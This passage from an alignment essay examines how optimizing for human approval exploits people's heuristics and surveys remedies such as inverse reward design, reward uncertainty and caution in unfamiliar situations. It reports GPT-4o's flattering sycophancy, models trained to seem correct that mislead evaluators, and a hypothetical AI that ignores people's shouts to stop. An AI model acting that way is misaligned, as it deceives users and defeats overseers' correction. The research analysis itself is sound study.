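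A competition tested rival algorithms on 3,521 people, with the same 100 choices and the same 25 rewards per side. One entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, placed rewards on the favoured side at regular, gradually lengthening intervals, and suspended the pattern whenever the player chose the other side. Looking for patterns is another habit that is useful outside the laboratory.

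Some people are harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial rewards in two similar games and classed 36% of the subjects as resistant. Subjects' behaviour before the manipulation began partly predicted who would be susceptible.

These adversaries differ from the AI in the argument, which is optimized only for a high score by the person's own standards. Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs to reach a separate target. So the games show that a learned model of people is enough to find their mistakes when a program looks for them, but not that a search for what people rate most highly will lead to those mistakes. Wen and colleagues' result is better evidence for that second claim, since their model was rewarded only for outputs that evaluators would probably approve of.

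### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later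 called the wrong decision.

This was an accident, not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment, without figures for how much each change contributed. But learning error alone can't easily explain the whole episode. If the reward had merely misrepresented what users liked, users should have disliked the result, and in the trial they didn't.

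Whether they were mistaken depends on what the thumb was supposed to express. Someone who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant is right that the answer was pleasant, but she has misjudged it if the thumb was supposed to express whether the answer helped her. In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Here too, people's quick verdict may differ from the one they would reach later.

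The correction came quickly too, and partly from users. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had convinced it that something was wrong. The testers' vague unease had also been right, which supports Shah's point that people have more than one way of noticing a bad outcome. But OpenAI had gone ahead with the release despite their unease because its quantitative results were favorable.

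### More claims than anyone can check

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

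The AI systems were more persuasive than any group of humans. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6, and elite debaters, some of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

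The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

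People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues suggest is that people use the number of arguments as a cue to the strength of a case, which would make it an evaluative heuristic in the full sense. A person who can produce 30 facts in a conversation has normally studied the subject, but an AI can produce them whether or not the case is good. The researchers say their data can't distinguish this explanation from two others. Each claim may persuade a little on its own merits, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader, and neither would have to involve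 a mistake.

A change of mind isn't necessarily an error because an AI caused it. Nobody knows the correct level of agreement with a policy, and a donation to Save the Children may be an excellent use of money. Only the findings about accuracy bear directly on heuristic error, and they concern people's trust in claims more than their judgement of outcomes. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

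Apart from the limits on length and speed, nobody had optimized the systems in this study against the people they talked to. The researchers told commercial models to use a strategy that had worked well in earlier research, and that was enough to beat champions. A system that learned from each conversation what moved a particular person would exert much more optimization pressure.

### Where approval is a good guide

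Optimizing for human approval often helps. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score improved for a long way before it fell, and OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Developers have used human preferences to train models for summarizing, answering questions and general assistance, and the models probably gained more than flattery from it. However, Wen and colleagues caution that developers commonly measure their progress with more human ratings, so a model that has learned to look better will score well there too.

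Wen and colleagues also ran the same training but rewarded the model for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Its answers improved, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often. So this kind of training doesn't necessarily make a model misleading. Approval is most reliable when people can check what they are approving. If the evaluators could have run all 34 tests in their ten minutes, their approval would have been nearly the same as correctness, and training on it should have worked about as well.

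Dai's comparison between human values and image classifiers may also have been too pessimistic. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes designed to fool machines also influence how people classify an image, but affect machines far more. This is evidence in favour of human judgement, but it is limited because the researchers designed the changes using models of machine vision. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did much better against people when it had learned from people, and image changes might also influence people more if they were designed using data from people.

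### Outcomes outside anyone's experience

In all these experiments, people judged familiar material: arguments about a text, short programs, paying squares, chatbot answers and government policies. If their judgement fails under selection even with such material, this supports premise 4 of the argument, since misjudged options were concentrated among those that people rated highly. It also means that an optimizer can cause trouble without leaving ordinary outcomes, for example by producing a false answer with a well-made argument.

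But none of the experiments tested how people judge outcomes unlike anything they have known, where failures should be worst if the argument is right. The measured losses were modest, such as two extra errors in 350 trials or a fifth of a player's choices. We can't infer from them how large the losses would be further from experience or under stronger optimization, where Demski and Garrabrant warn that a measure can fail suddenly.

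Probably nobody could run the full test. Wen and colleagues could count mistakes because other people had already worked out the right answers. No such answers exist for a way of life that nobody has lived, and living it might change people's standards, as the drug would.

As a smaller test, researchers could learn the criteria of people with little experience of some kind of outcome, search widely for whatever scores highest by those criteria, and ask people with long experience to judge the result. In a care home, this might mean learning from managers in their first month and showing the highest-scoring plans to nurses with 20 years on the wards. If the nurses mostly approved, that would count against premise 2, because the beginners' rules would have held up beyond the cases that formed them. If the nurses were appalled, the test would measure the error in the beginners' heuristics outside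 their own experience, but only for outcomes that other people have experienced.

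## Keeping the AI uncertain about the criteria

Nurses with 20 years on the wards would know things that a new manager's rules leave out. An AI that has learned only those rules can't supply that knowledge, but it can allow for the possibility that something is missing. In one proposed remedy, the AI therefore treats what it has learned about people's verdicts as evidence about worth, rather than as the definition of worth. It keeps several hypotheses about V that all fit the evidence, and avoids options that score terribly under some of them, even if those options score best under others.

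### A reward as a clue to what its designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a robot. An engineer called Alice wants the robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. But the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalize. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

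Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should interpret the reward in the context in which Alice wrote it. They assume designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the designers' true standards, in the environment they have in mind. On Alice's lava-free training map, a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers, so the robot should consider it just as likely that she wanted lava penalized.

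In the mathematical version, a path's reward is w·φ, where φ lists the path's features (such as how much grass it crosses) and w gives the weight of each feature. If Alice writes the weights w̃, the probability that her true weights are w is

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely the robot thought w was before it saw her reward. φ̃ is the average features of the paths the robot takes on the training map when it follows her reward, so w·φ̃ measures how good those paths are if w is right. β is how good a designer she is, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make any reward she might have written look good.

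No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero there and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to a step on lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, but reading it doesn't change the robot's probabilities.

That doubt alone won't keep the robot out of the lava, because the three values average 0 and a robot that maximizes expected reward will act as though lava were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of weights from its posterior (its probabilities after seeing the reward), scores each path using the sampled weights that give it the lowest reward, and takes the path with the highest score. If the sample includes −10 for lava, the robot drives around it.

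Judging the worst case also requires a baseline, because rewards are relative. If the baseline is a single action with its reward set to zero, the robot will choose that action unless an alternative is better under every set of weights it considers. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' trials, the best baseline was the average behaviour from the training map, which made the robot fall back on roughly what it would have done there. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation.

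"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new map was 5% lava. A robot that was uncertain about its reward entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors had always agreed on the training map, but on the new map one of them read lava as the target. The uncertain robot went to the real target, where the sensors still agreed.

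In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw readings per square, none of which stood for lava. It still avoided the lava when Alice had fitted her reward to the raw readings. Every method did much worse when she had based her reward on a classifier whose only labels were grass, dirt and target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and sometimes labeled it "target". An AI that relies on a care home's records can have the same problem. If the only entry for a sedated resident is "content", the AI can't tell that there is anything to doubt.

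Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would also drive around a giant pot of gold. They think the robot will have to ask the designer when it is in doubt.

### When experience is the designer

People's rules of thumb resemble Alice's reward in some ways. The woman in the café example kept trusting full rooms because they had usually meant good lunches, in a town where crowds gathered for the food. Until a coach arrived, a rule that made no exception for coach parties would have served her exactly as well as one that did. An AI that reasoned as the robot does would conclude that her rule gives no evidence about the food when the room is full of coach passengers.

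Inverse reward design is directly relevant to heuristic error because the robot can read Alice's reward exactly, so it has no learning error. It is uncertain only about whether the reward captures what she wanted, and this uncertainty remains even when an AI has learned people's heuristics correctly.

But the method infers whatever the designer was selecting for. The woman's lunches shaped her café rule, so an AI would correctly infer that the rule is about good food. If it applied the same formula to an evolved heuristic, such as our liking for contentment, it would infer that the goal was reproduction. This is the mismatch behind the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad examine. Somebody therefore has to decide which influences on a rule count as its designer, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

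The robot also has Alice's training map, but nobody has a similar map of the outcomes on which people formed their heuristics. Heavy sedation appears in the care home's history, so an AI that relied only on that history might conclude that the manager had tested her rule on it, though it was too rare for her to have done so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a simple model in which Alice's errors are random, and they leave consistent biases to later work.

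People do have an advantage over Alice in that they judge similar things by different rules in different settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and one underlying reward is inferred by treating them all as observations of it. An AI might do something similar with the manager. At work she goes by what the residents tell the nurses, but when she visits her own mother she may care most about whether her mother knows who she is. The two rules give similar results for ordinary homes but very different ones for heavy sedation. An AI that treated both as clues to V would have a reason to doubt sedation that it could not have found in her decisions at work.

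### Two kinds of doubt

An AI that has watched the manager may be unsure which rule she uses, for example whether she would give sedation a 10 or a 7. It may also be unsure whether her rule tracks how well the residents' lives are going. More observation will remove the first doubt but may never remove the second, because the manager follows her rule whether or not it is a good one.

Suppose she picks the plan with the highest reported contentment. Her choice is equally likely whether contentment is what matters or only the cue she relies on, so seeing it should leave the odds of these two hypotheses unchanged. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* contains a formal case in which an agent has two hypotheses about its reward that recommend different actions, and no observation could show which is true. The agent can only weight the two rewards by the probabilities it started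 with.

Behaviour does contain some information about V, because people drop rules that keep failing, but that information covers only outcomes they have lived through.

Most current methods for measuring uncertainty in learned rewards measure the first kind of doubt. A common method is to train an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that learn the same task separately, and to look at how far their scores for an answer differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining such scores are versions of one formula:

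effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Here r is the uncertain score and E averages over the ensemble. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores but must pay for how far he shifts it, with β as the price. When β is very large, he can't afford to change anything, and the effective reward is the ensemble's average score. When β is close to 0, he can do as he likes, and it is the lowest score that any member gives. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

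effective reward = μ − σ²/2β.

For example, suppose eight of ten models score an answer 10 and two score it 0. The average is 8. The full formula gives about 5.9 if β is 5 and about 1.6 if β is 1. The bell-curve version gives 6.2 and −0.9 for the same values of β. The −0.9 is lower than any model's score because these scores don't follow a bell curve.

Hahami and colleagues note that the correction is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. With five models, the typical error in σ² is about 71%. They also cite earlier findings that ensemble members can share the same failures. If every member learned from people who approve of false but well-argued answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, they may all agree on a high score for such an answer.

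Under faithful recovery, this protection disappears completely. Early on, the AI may have seen few cases of sedation, so its models give the plan an average of 9 with σ = 3. If β is 1, the effective reward is 9 − 9/2 = 4.5, and the AI prefers attentive care. As the AI learns the manager's rule, the average rises to 10 and σ falls to 0, so the effective reward rises to 10. Sedation is then the top plan for any β, so learning more about the manager has made the AI less safe.

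Error bars have the same limit. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward and choose the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. But "best" here means best by the reward assumed to underlie the raters' preferences, so with unlimited data the interval for sedation would close in on 10.

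Their model also assumes that all raters share one reward and differ in how reliably their choices follow it. If experienced nurses kept voting against sedation while everyone else approved, the method could score the nurses as unreliable or even perverse. Such a score may be right for careless raters, but the method also discards disagreement that could have been evidence about V.

### Doubt in the care home

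To protect the residents, the AI has to doubt whether the manager's rule tracks V. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to the view that stated contentment is what matters, which makes sedation worth 10. It gives the other 0.1 to a rival view on which sedation is worth −100. The expected worth of sedation is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

The new therapy is worth 9 on both views, so the AI chooses it, even though it thinks the manager's rule is very probably right. Unlike the robot, the AI doesn't need a special aversion to risk, because the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. If the rival view put sedation at 0 instead of −100, sedation and the therapy would tie at 9.

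The AI goes back to favoring sedation once its confidence in the contentment view rises above 109/110, or about 99.1%. An AI that confused the two kinds of doubt could reach that level quickly. At a confidence of 0.9, the odds on the contentment view are 9 to 1, and the threshold is 109 to 1. Suppose the AI mistakenly believes that each of the manager's decisions is 10% more likely if contentment is what matters than if it isn't. After 27 decisions it would order the sedatives, even though those decisions had shown only that she is consistent.

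The result also depends on how the AI puts the two views on one scale. Dividing all the rival view's scores by 20 doesn't change its ranking of the plans, but the expected worth of sedation becomes 8.5 and that of the therapy about 8.1. The AI can't learn which scale is right by observing the manager's choices.

The therapy wins only because the example assumes it scores 9 on both views. In practice, an untried therapy would have effects that nobody had judged. An AI that planned for the worst case, like Alice's robot, might avoid both the therapy and the sedation and settle for attentive care.

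### What happens when the AI stops doubting

Eliezer Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe the general problem in the Arbital article on Goodhart's curse. V is what people truly value. T is the formal target that the programmers give the AI, hoping it means V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. If T is "whatever people's own heuristics favour", then T is H, U is Ĥ, and faithful recovery means that U equals T.

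The hope is that the AI will be unsure about T wherever U differs from V, since that is where people forgot to tell it something. A cautious AI would then avoid those places. Yudkowsky objects that a wide search will find the exceptions, including options where the AI has underestimated its own uncertainty and options where T is perfectly clear but wrong.

In his example, the programmers define human values somehow in terms of human brains. While the AI is young, it knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence about T, and it listens when they warn it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and settles every question about T. It finds that, under the definition, it should give people heroin, because that is what brains maximally want. People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about brains that the definition requires,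 so it learns nothing new about its goal from their shouting. T was wrong from the beginning, but the AI's ignorance of brains had protected people by giving it a reason to listen to them.

Yudkowsky objects to giving the AI a target about which it can never become certain, because if the AI can't get strong evidence about the target, then people's behaviour won't count as strong evidence either, and the AI will again ignore the shouting. A third possibility is to have the AI consider a very wide range of values and avoid anything that might be terrible by any of them. An AI cautious enough for this to be safe might never act. Or its caution might be so inconvenient that the programmers switch it off in cases that seem safe, and the search would then find any flaws in their idea of a safe case.

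The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because weak evidence can still change the AI's decision. Suppose the AI is 99.5% confident that contentment is what matters, which gives sedation an expected worth of 9.45, more than the therapy's. A nurse then protests, and the AI considers her protest three times as likely if the rival view is right. Its confidence falls only to 98.5%, but the expected worth of sedation falls to about 8.4, so the AI now chooses the therapy without having settled which view is right.

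This works only if the AI's designers let protests count as evidence about V. If they define V as the manager's verdict, a nurse's protest gives the AI information only about the nurse. An AI that understands people well enough to predict the protest should take it into account before anyone protests.

### Telling the AI what we know about Goodhart's law

Armstrong thinks an AI can avoid much of the damage if its designers build everything they know into its uncertainty about the criteria. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he asks how much follows from knowing only that Goodhart's law exists. In his example, a nail factory's AI maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal, but the owners want nails. If the AI thinks its measure is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the errors cancel out and it maximizes straight metal as before.

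But we also expect that pushing the measure to its limit will leave us worse off than some default, such as carrying on as usual. That rules out every hypothesis about the true goal under which the metal-maximizing plan does better than the default. The errors no longer cancel, and the AI will generally choose a different plan. Armstrong adds that a more powerful AI's best plan gets a higher score, so this knowledge rules out more hypotheses.

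In the care home, the AI would learn that whichever plan gets the highest contentment score is worth less than routine care, so it would reject sedation. But a slightly smaller dose might score 9.9, and what the AI has learned doesn't apply to that plan unless it also assumes that similar plans have similar faults. A reader of Armstrong's post raised a more general version of this objection, that the AI can find a very different plan that exploits the measure in a new way. Armstrong says that this knowledge isn't enough to lead the AI to a good goal.

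*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a case with more information. An AI has a budget of 1,000 to spend on raising any of 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. If the AI maximizes the average of the five, it raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105, it also spends some of the budget on the other 1,000, but almost none on those that take a lot of the budget to raise.

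Armstrong then assumes that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can ruin the rest, so he sets the value of the whole to the lowest of the 105 variables. When 40 of the unknown variables take a lot of resources to raise, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the AI raises all 1,005 to the same level. He finds this close to what we would want. But if returns follow a square root, which fits the figure of 14, the five things people certainly care about fall from 14 to about 0.6, because the AI is also protecting 900 things that nobody wants.

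### Hypotheses that are missing

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 reply to Armstrong, questions whether this kind of uncertainty can withstand strong optimization at all. If no single approximate goal is safe to maximize, it is hard to see why a weighted average of several should be, since the average is another approximate goal. A hypothesis's weight only determines how much loss on that hypothesis the AI will accept for a gain on another. With the care home's weights, the AI will accept a loss of almost 9 points on the rival view for each point of contentment gained. If the contentment scale had no upper limit and a stronger drug scored 22 on it, the AI would choose that drug over the therapy, even though the drug still scored −100 on the rival view.

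Dividing the probability evenly doesn't ensure a compromise either. One example in the discussion is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples. If an object that served as both took more material to make, the AI would do better to gamble and fill the universe with one of them.

Armstrong answered that a true goal with less than half the weight risks complete neglect only if its value changes roughly in proportion to the resources it gets. If value drops steeply when something essential runs short, the AI has a strong reason to prevent every such shortage. Much of what people care about plausibly works this way, but the AI has to be told about the steep drops.

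*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises the larger worry that the true criteria may not be among the AI's hypotheses. Suppose the AI considers only the contentment view and a rival view that counts health, alertness and knowing one's family. It thinks of hiring actors to visit residents and convincingly play their children. The residents are delighted, wide awake, and sure they know who has come to see them. The plan may score very highly on both views as the AI has written them down, in which case the AI won't reject it, however cautious it is about which view is right. A person would object that the residents are being deceived, but neither view counts deception against a plan.

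Armstrong accepts this limit in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), where he says that the problem will always remain if the AI's goal leaves out a key variable. For example, if an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no adjustment of the two will ever make it care about happiness. He had hoped to make the list of variables complete by defining human preferences through a set procedure and starting with an enormous range of possibilities, and he was looking for ways for an AI to add variables as it learned.

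In the same post, Armstrong argues against planning for the worst case. If only one of a trillion trillion possible variables matters, a worst-case planner has to protect all of them as though each mattered. If one of them is already in a terrible state, the planner will sacrifice any amount of other value for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong thinks any good reason for caution should be reflected in the probabilities and the stakes, so that the AI can weigh it against other things.

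A reader objected using the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield. If an opponent chose where to put the mines, the driver should plan for the worst placement, not the average one. The care home's AI has no opponent, but its own search has a similar effect because it favours plans that its hypotheses overrate. Averaging works well when errors fall at random across the options, but the argument about wide searches gives a reason to think they won't.

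### Trusting a model only where it has worked

An AI capable enough to be dangerous might handle all this without special instructions. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* argues that such an AI would have to be good at science, and that doing science reliably requires using models only within the range where they are valid. An engineer who has tested a steel beam up to ten tonnes doesn't assume that it will bear a thousand. Similarly, the AI should distrust a record score for a way of life that nobody has lived.

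This seems right about an AI that regards the manager's rule as a model of how well the residents are doing. It would notice that people had checked the rule almost entirely on residents who were awake, and it would treat a 10 from a sedated ward as outside the tested range. But a scientist could also study the manager's verdicts for their own sake. Under faithful recovery, a model of those verdicts is correct for every outcome, including sedation, so this scientist would predict her approval perfectly and have no professional reason to doubt the plan.

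Even with the right project, the AI can extend the tested range only by finding out how good new outcomes really are. To judge a new way of living, it would have to rely on the kind of judgement it was trying to test.

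## Acting conservatively in unfamiliar situations

An AI that can't tell whether a new way of living would be good may still be able to tell that nobody has lived that way. A conservative AI acts on that knowledge. When it finds a sign that a plan or situation is unfamiliar, it lowers the plan's score, stops, or asks someone. Unlike an AI that weighs several hypotheses about V, it doesn't need an alternative theory of what makes a life go well.

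This helps under faithful recovery, when the AI no longer doubts the manager's verdicts, because heavy sedation still makes up only 0.1% of past practice however well the AI knows her. The protection lasts as long as the AI measures familiarity by what people have experienced. An AI that had simulated a million sedated wards might count heavy sedation as familiar, although no person had learned anything from the simulations.

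### Lowering the score of rare plans

The AI could subtract a penalty from each plan's score according to how rare the plan has been:

adjusted score = H − λ × (−ln p).

Here p is the plan's share of past practice and λ is the strength of the penalty. Each tenfold drop in p costs a plan 2.3 × λ points. These are the adjusted scores of the care home's four plans:

| Plan | H | p | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
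|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 5 | 0.900 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Attentive care | 8 | 0.099 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Heavy sedation | 10 | 0.001 | 8.6 | 3.1 | −3.8 |
| A new therapy | 9 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

Sedation wins if λ is below about 0.44, attentive care wins between 0.44 and 1.36, and routine care wins above that. Sedation scores 2 points more than attentive care but is 99 times rarer, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so the penalty outweighs the extra points once λ exceeds 2/4.6, or about 0.44.

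The manager needs a λ in the middle range, but she can't use her own scores to find it. Sedation scores highest, so judged by those scores, any λ that rules it out looks too high. Only someone who knows that sedation is terrible can see that 0.3 is too low, and that person could simply forbid sedation. A very high λ would be safe, but the residents would then get routine care, worth 5, instead of attentive care, worth 8.

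There may be no middle range of λ in which attentive care wins. If heavy sedation made up 5% of past practice and routine care 85.1%, sedation would win for any λ below about 1.76 and routine care for any λ above it. With sedation that common, people might have corrected the manager's rule, but only if somebody had noticed the harm.

The new therapy never wins, because −ln 0 is infinite and any positive λ rules it out. Here that loses only 1 point, the difference between the therapy and attentive care, but the penalty would also exclude a therapy worth 900. Assigning the therapy a tiny share of past practice, say one case in 10,000, doesn't help, because sedation would still have both the higher score and the larger share, and so would beat it at every λ. The therapy could win only if the AI can recognize that the therapy resembles ordinary care more than sedation does.

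### Using prediction error as the penalty

Many kinds of option have no past share to count. Two written answers to the same maths problem rarely match word for word, so almost every answer is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures unfamiliarity by prediction error instead. In research on exploration, a program gets a bonus for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest something new. Yu and colleagues borrow this idea but turn the bonus into a penalty.

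Their method starts with a reward model. As it reads an answer, its inner layers turn the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers freeze this model and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers for ordinary answers. The predictor then does well on similar answers and badly on strange ones, and its squared error α becomes the penalty:

adjusted score = r̂ − λα,

where r̂ is the reward model's score. Training the predictor requires no human ratings. It also ends before anyone uses the system, so a strange kind of answer doesn't become familiar just because the system keeps producing it.

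In the experiments, a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest adjusted score. The table gives the percentage of problems the system got right, first with the number of answers that gave the highest percentage and then with 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
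| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the school problems, the penalty removed most of the damage from searching widely. The predictor was trained only on answers to those problems, but it also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, the system did best when it picked the most ordinary-looking answer without using the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's preferences made the results worse, and the answer it ranked highest out of 512 was correct less than 2% of the time.

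Some of the improvement may come simply from better formatting. Out of 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong, and missing the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. This is useful, but it is easier than detecting a mistake in the reasoning of a well-presented answer.

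How well the penalty works also depends on which features the predictor has to reproduce. When the researchers used a random network's output in place of the reward model's inner numbers, accuracy at 512 answers never rose above 74.9%, whatever the value of λ. The predictors that reproduced the inner numbers most accurately made less effective penalties. Yu and colleagues think these predictors had become too good at reproducing the numbers for strange answers as well as ordinary ones.

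The researchers could tune λ, which ran from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), because they knew the right answers. In that test, accuracy with 512 answers was 72.5% at λ = 0.2 and 81.0% at λ = 0.8. The manager has no answer key, so she can't measure accuracy to find out whether her λ is too low.

Yu and colleagues also prove that such a penalty helps in a simplified model. Each answer is a point drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in a space with many dimensions. The true reward is a linear function of a few familiar directions in that space. The learned reward matches the true reward exactly in those directions but adds errors in all the others. The predictor was trained only on points in the familiar directions, so its error measures how far an answer strays from them.

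Without the penalty, the answer the system chooses achieves on average a fraction 1/√(1 + s²) of the best available reward, where s is the size of the errors relative to the true reward. If the errors and the true reward are equally large, this fraction is 71%, however many answers the system compares. With a strong enough penalty, the chosen answer's reward stays within a fixed amount of the best available reward. The best available reward keeps growing as the system compares more answers, so the fraction approaches 100%.

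So a wider search always improves the result in this model, even without the penalty. The theorem covers errors that only make the improvement smaller than predicted, and it doesn't explain the declines in the experiments. It also assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on anything unfamiliar. If that held in the care home, nothing new about the therapy could make it better than attentive care, and caution would have no downside. The theorem therefore shows a benefit of caution under an assumption that rules out its main drawback.

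### Stopping when something looks wrong

An AI can decline to act instead of scoring strange options lower. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way to encourage this, which is to tell the AI that it may quit. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each request was innocent but left out something important. In one, a user wants all his Bitcoin sent to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses, and a transfer to the wrong one can't be reversed.

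A mild version of the instructions mentioned that the agent could quit at any time. A stricter version required it to quit if no available action was safe, or if it lacked information it needed to act safely. Another language model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3. The strict version raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The mild version raised safety by 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with the mild version noticed that there were two addresses but still sent the money to the first one.

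Every task contained a trap, so the small average loss of helpfulness doesn't show that quitting would reduce helpfulness just as little in ordinary work. Most of the models also had little helpfulness to lose, since all but one began below 1.2 out of 3. The models also differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o gained about as much safety but lost 0.3 points of helpfulness, and the smallest Llama model never quit.

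These instructions rely on the agent to recognize the danger. A note with two addresses is easy to recognize as a problem. An AI that has faithfully learned the manager's rule would find no such problem with sedation, so it would stop only if it could also notice that the plan was unusual and had a reason to care.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what she would do. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. At each of T steps, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

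Under the algorithm, the agent mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and it asks her at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which she chose the action it is about to take. As the number of steps T grows, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero, and so does the proportion of steps on which the agent asks.

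The proof assumes local generalization, which means that when the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the resulting loss of safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this second condition, any agent that asks the mentor ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their example divides the possible situations into so many small regions, each with its own correct action, that the agent often has to act in a region where it has never asked.

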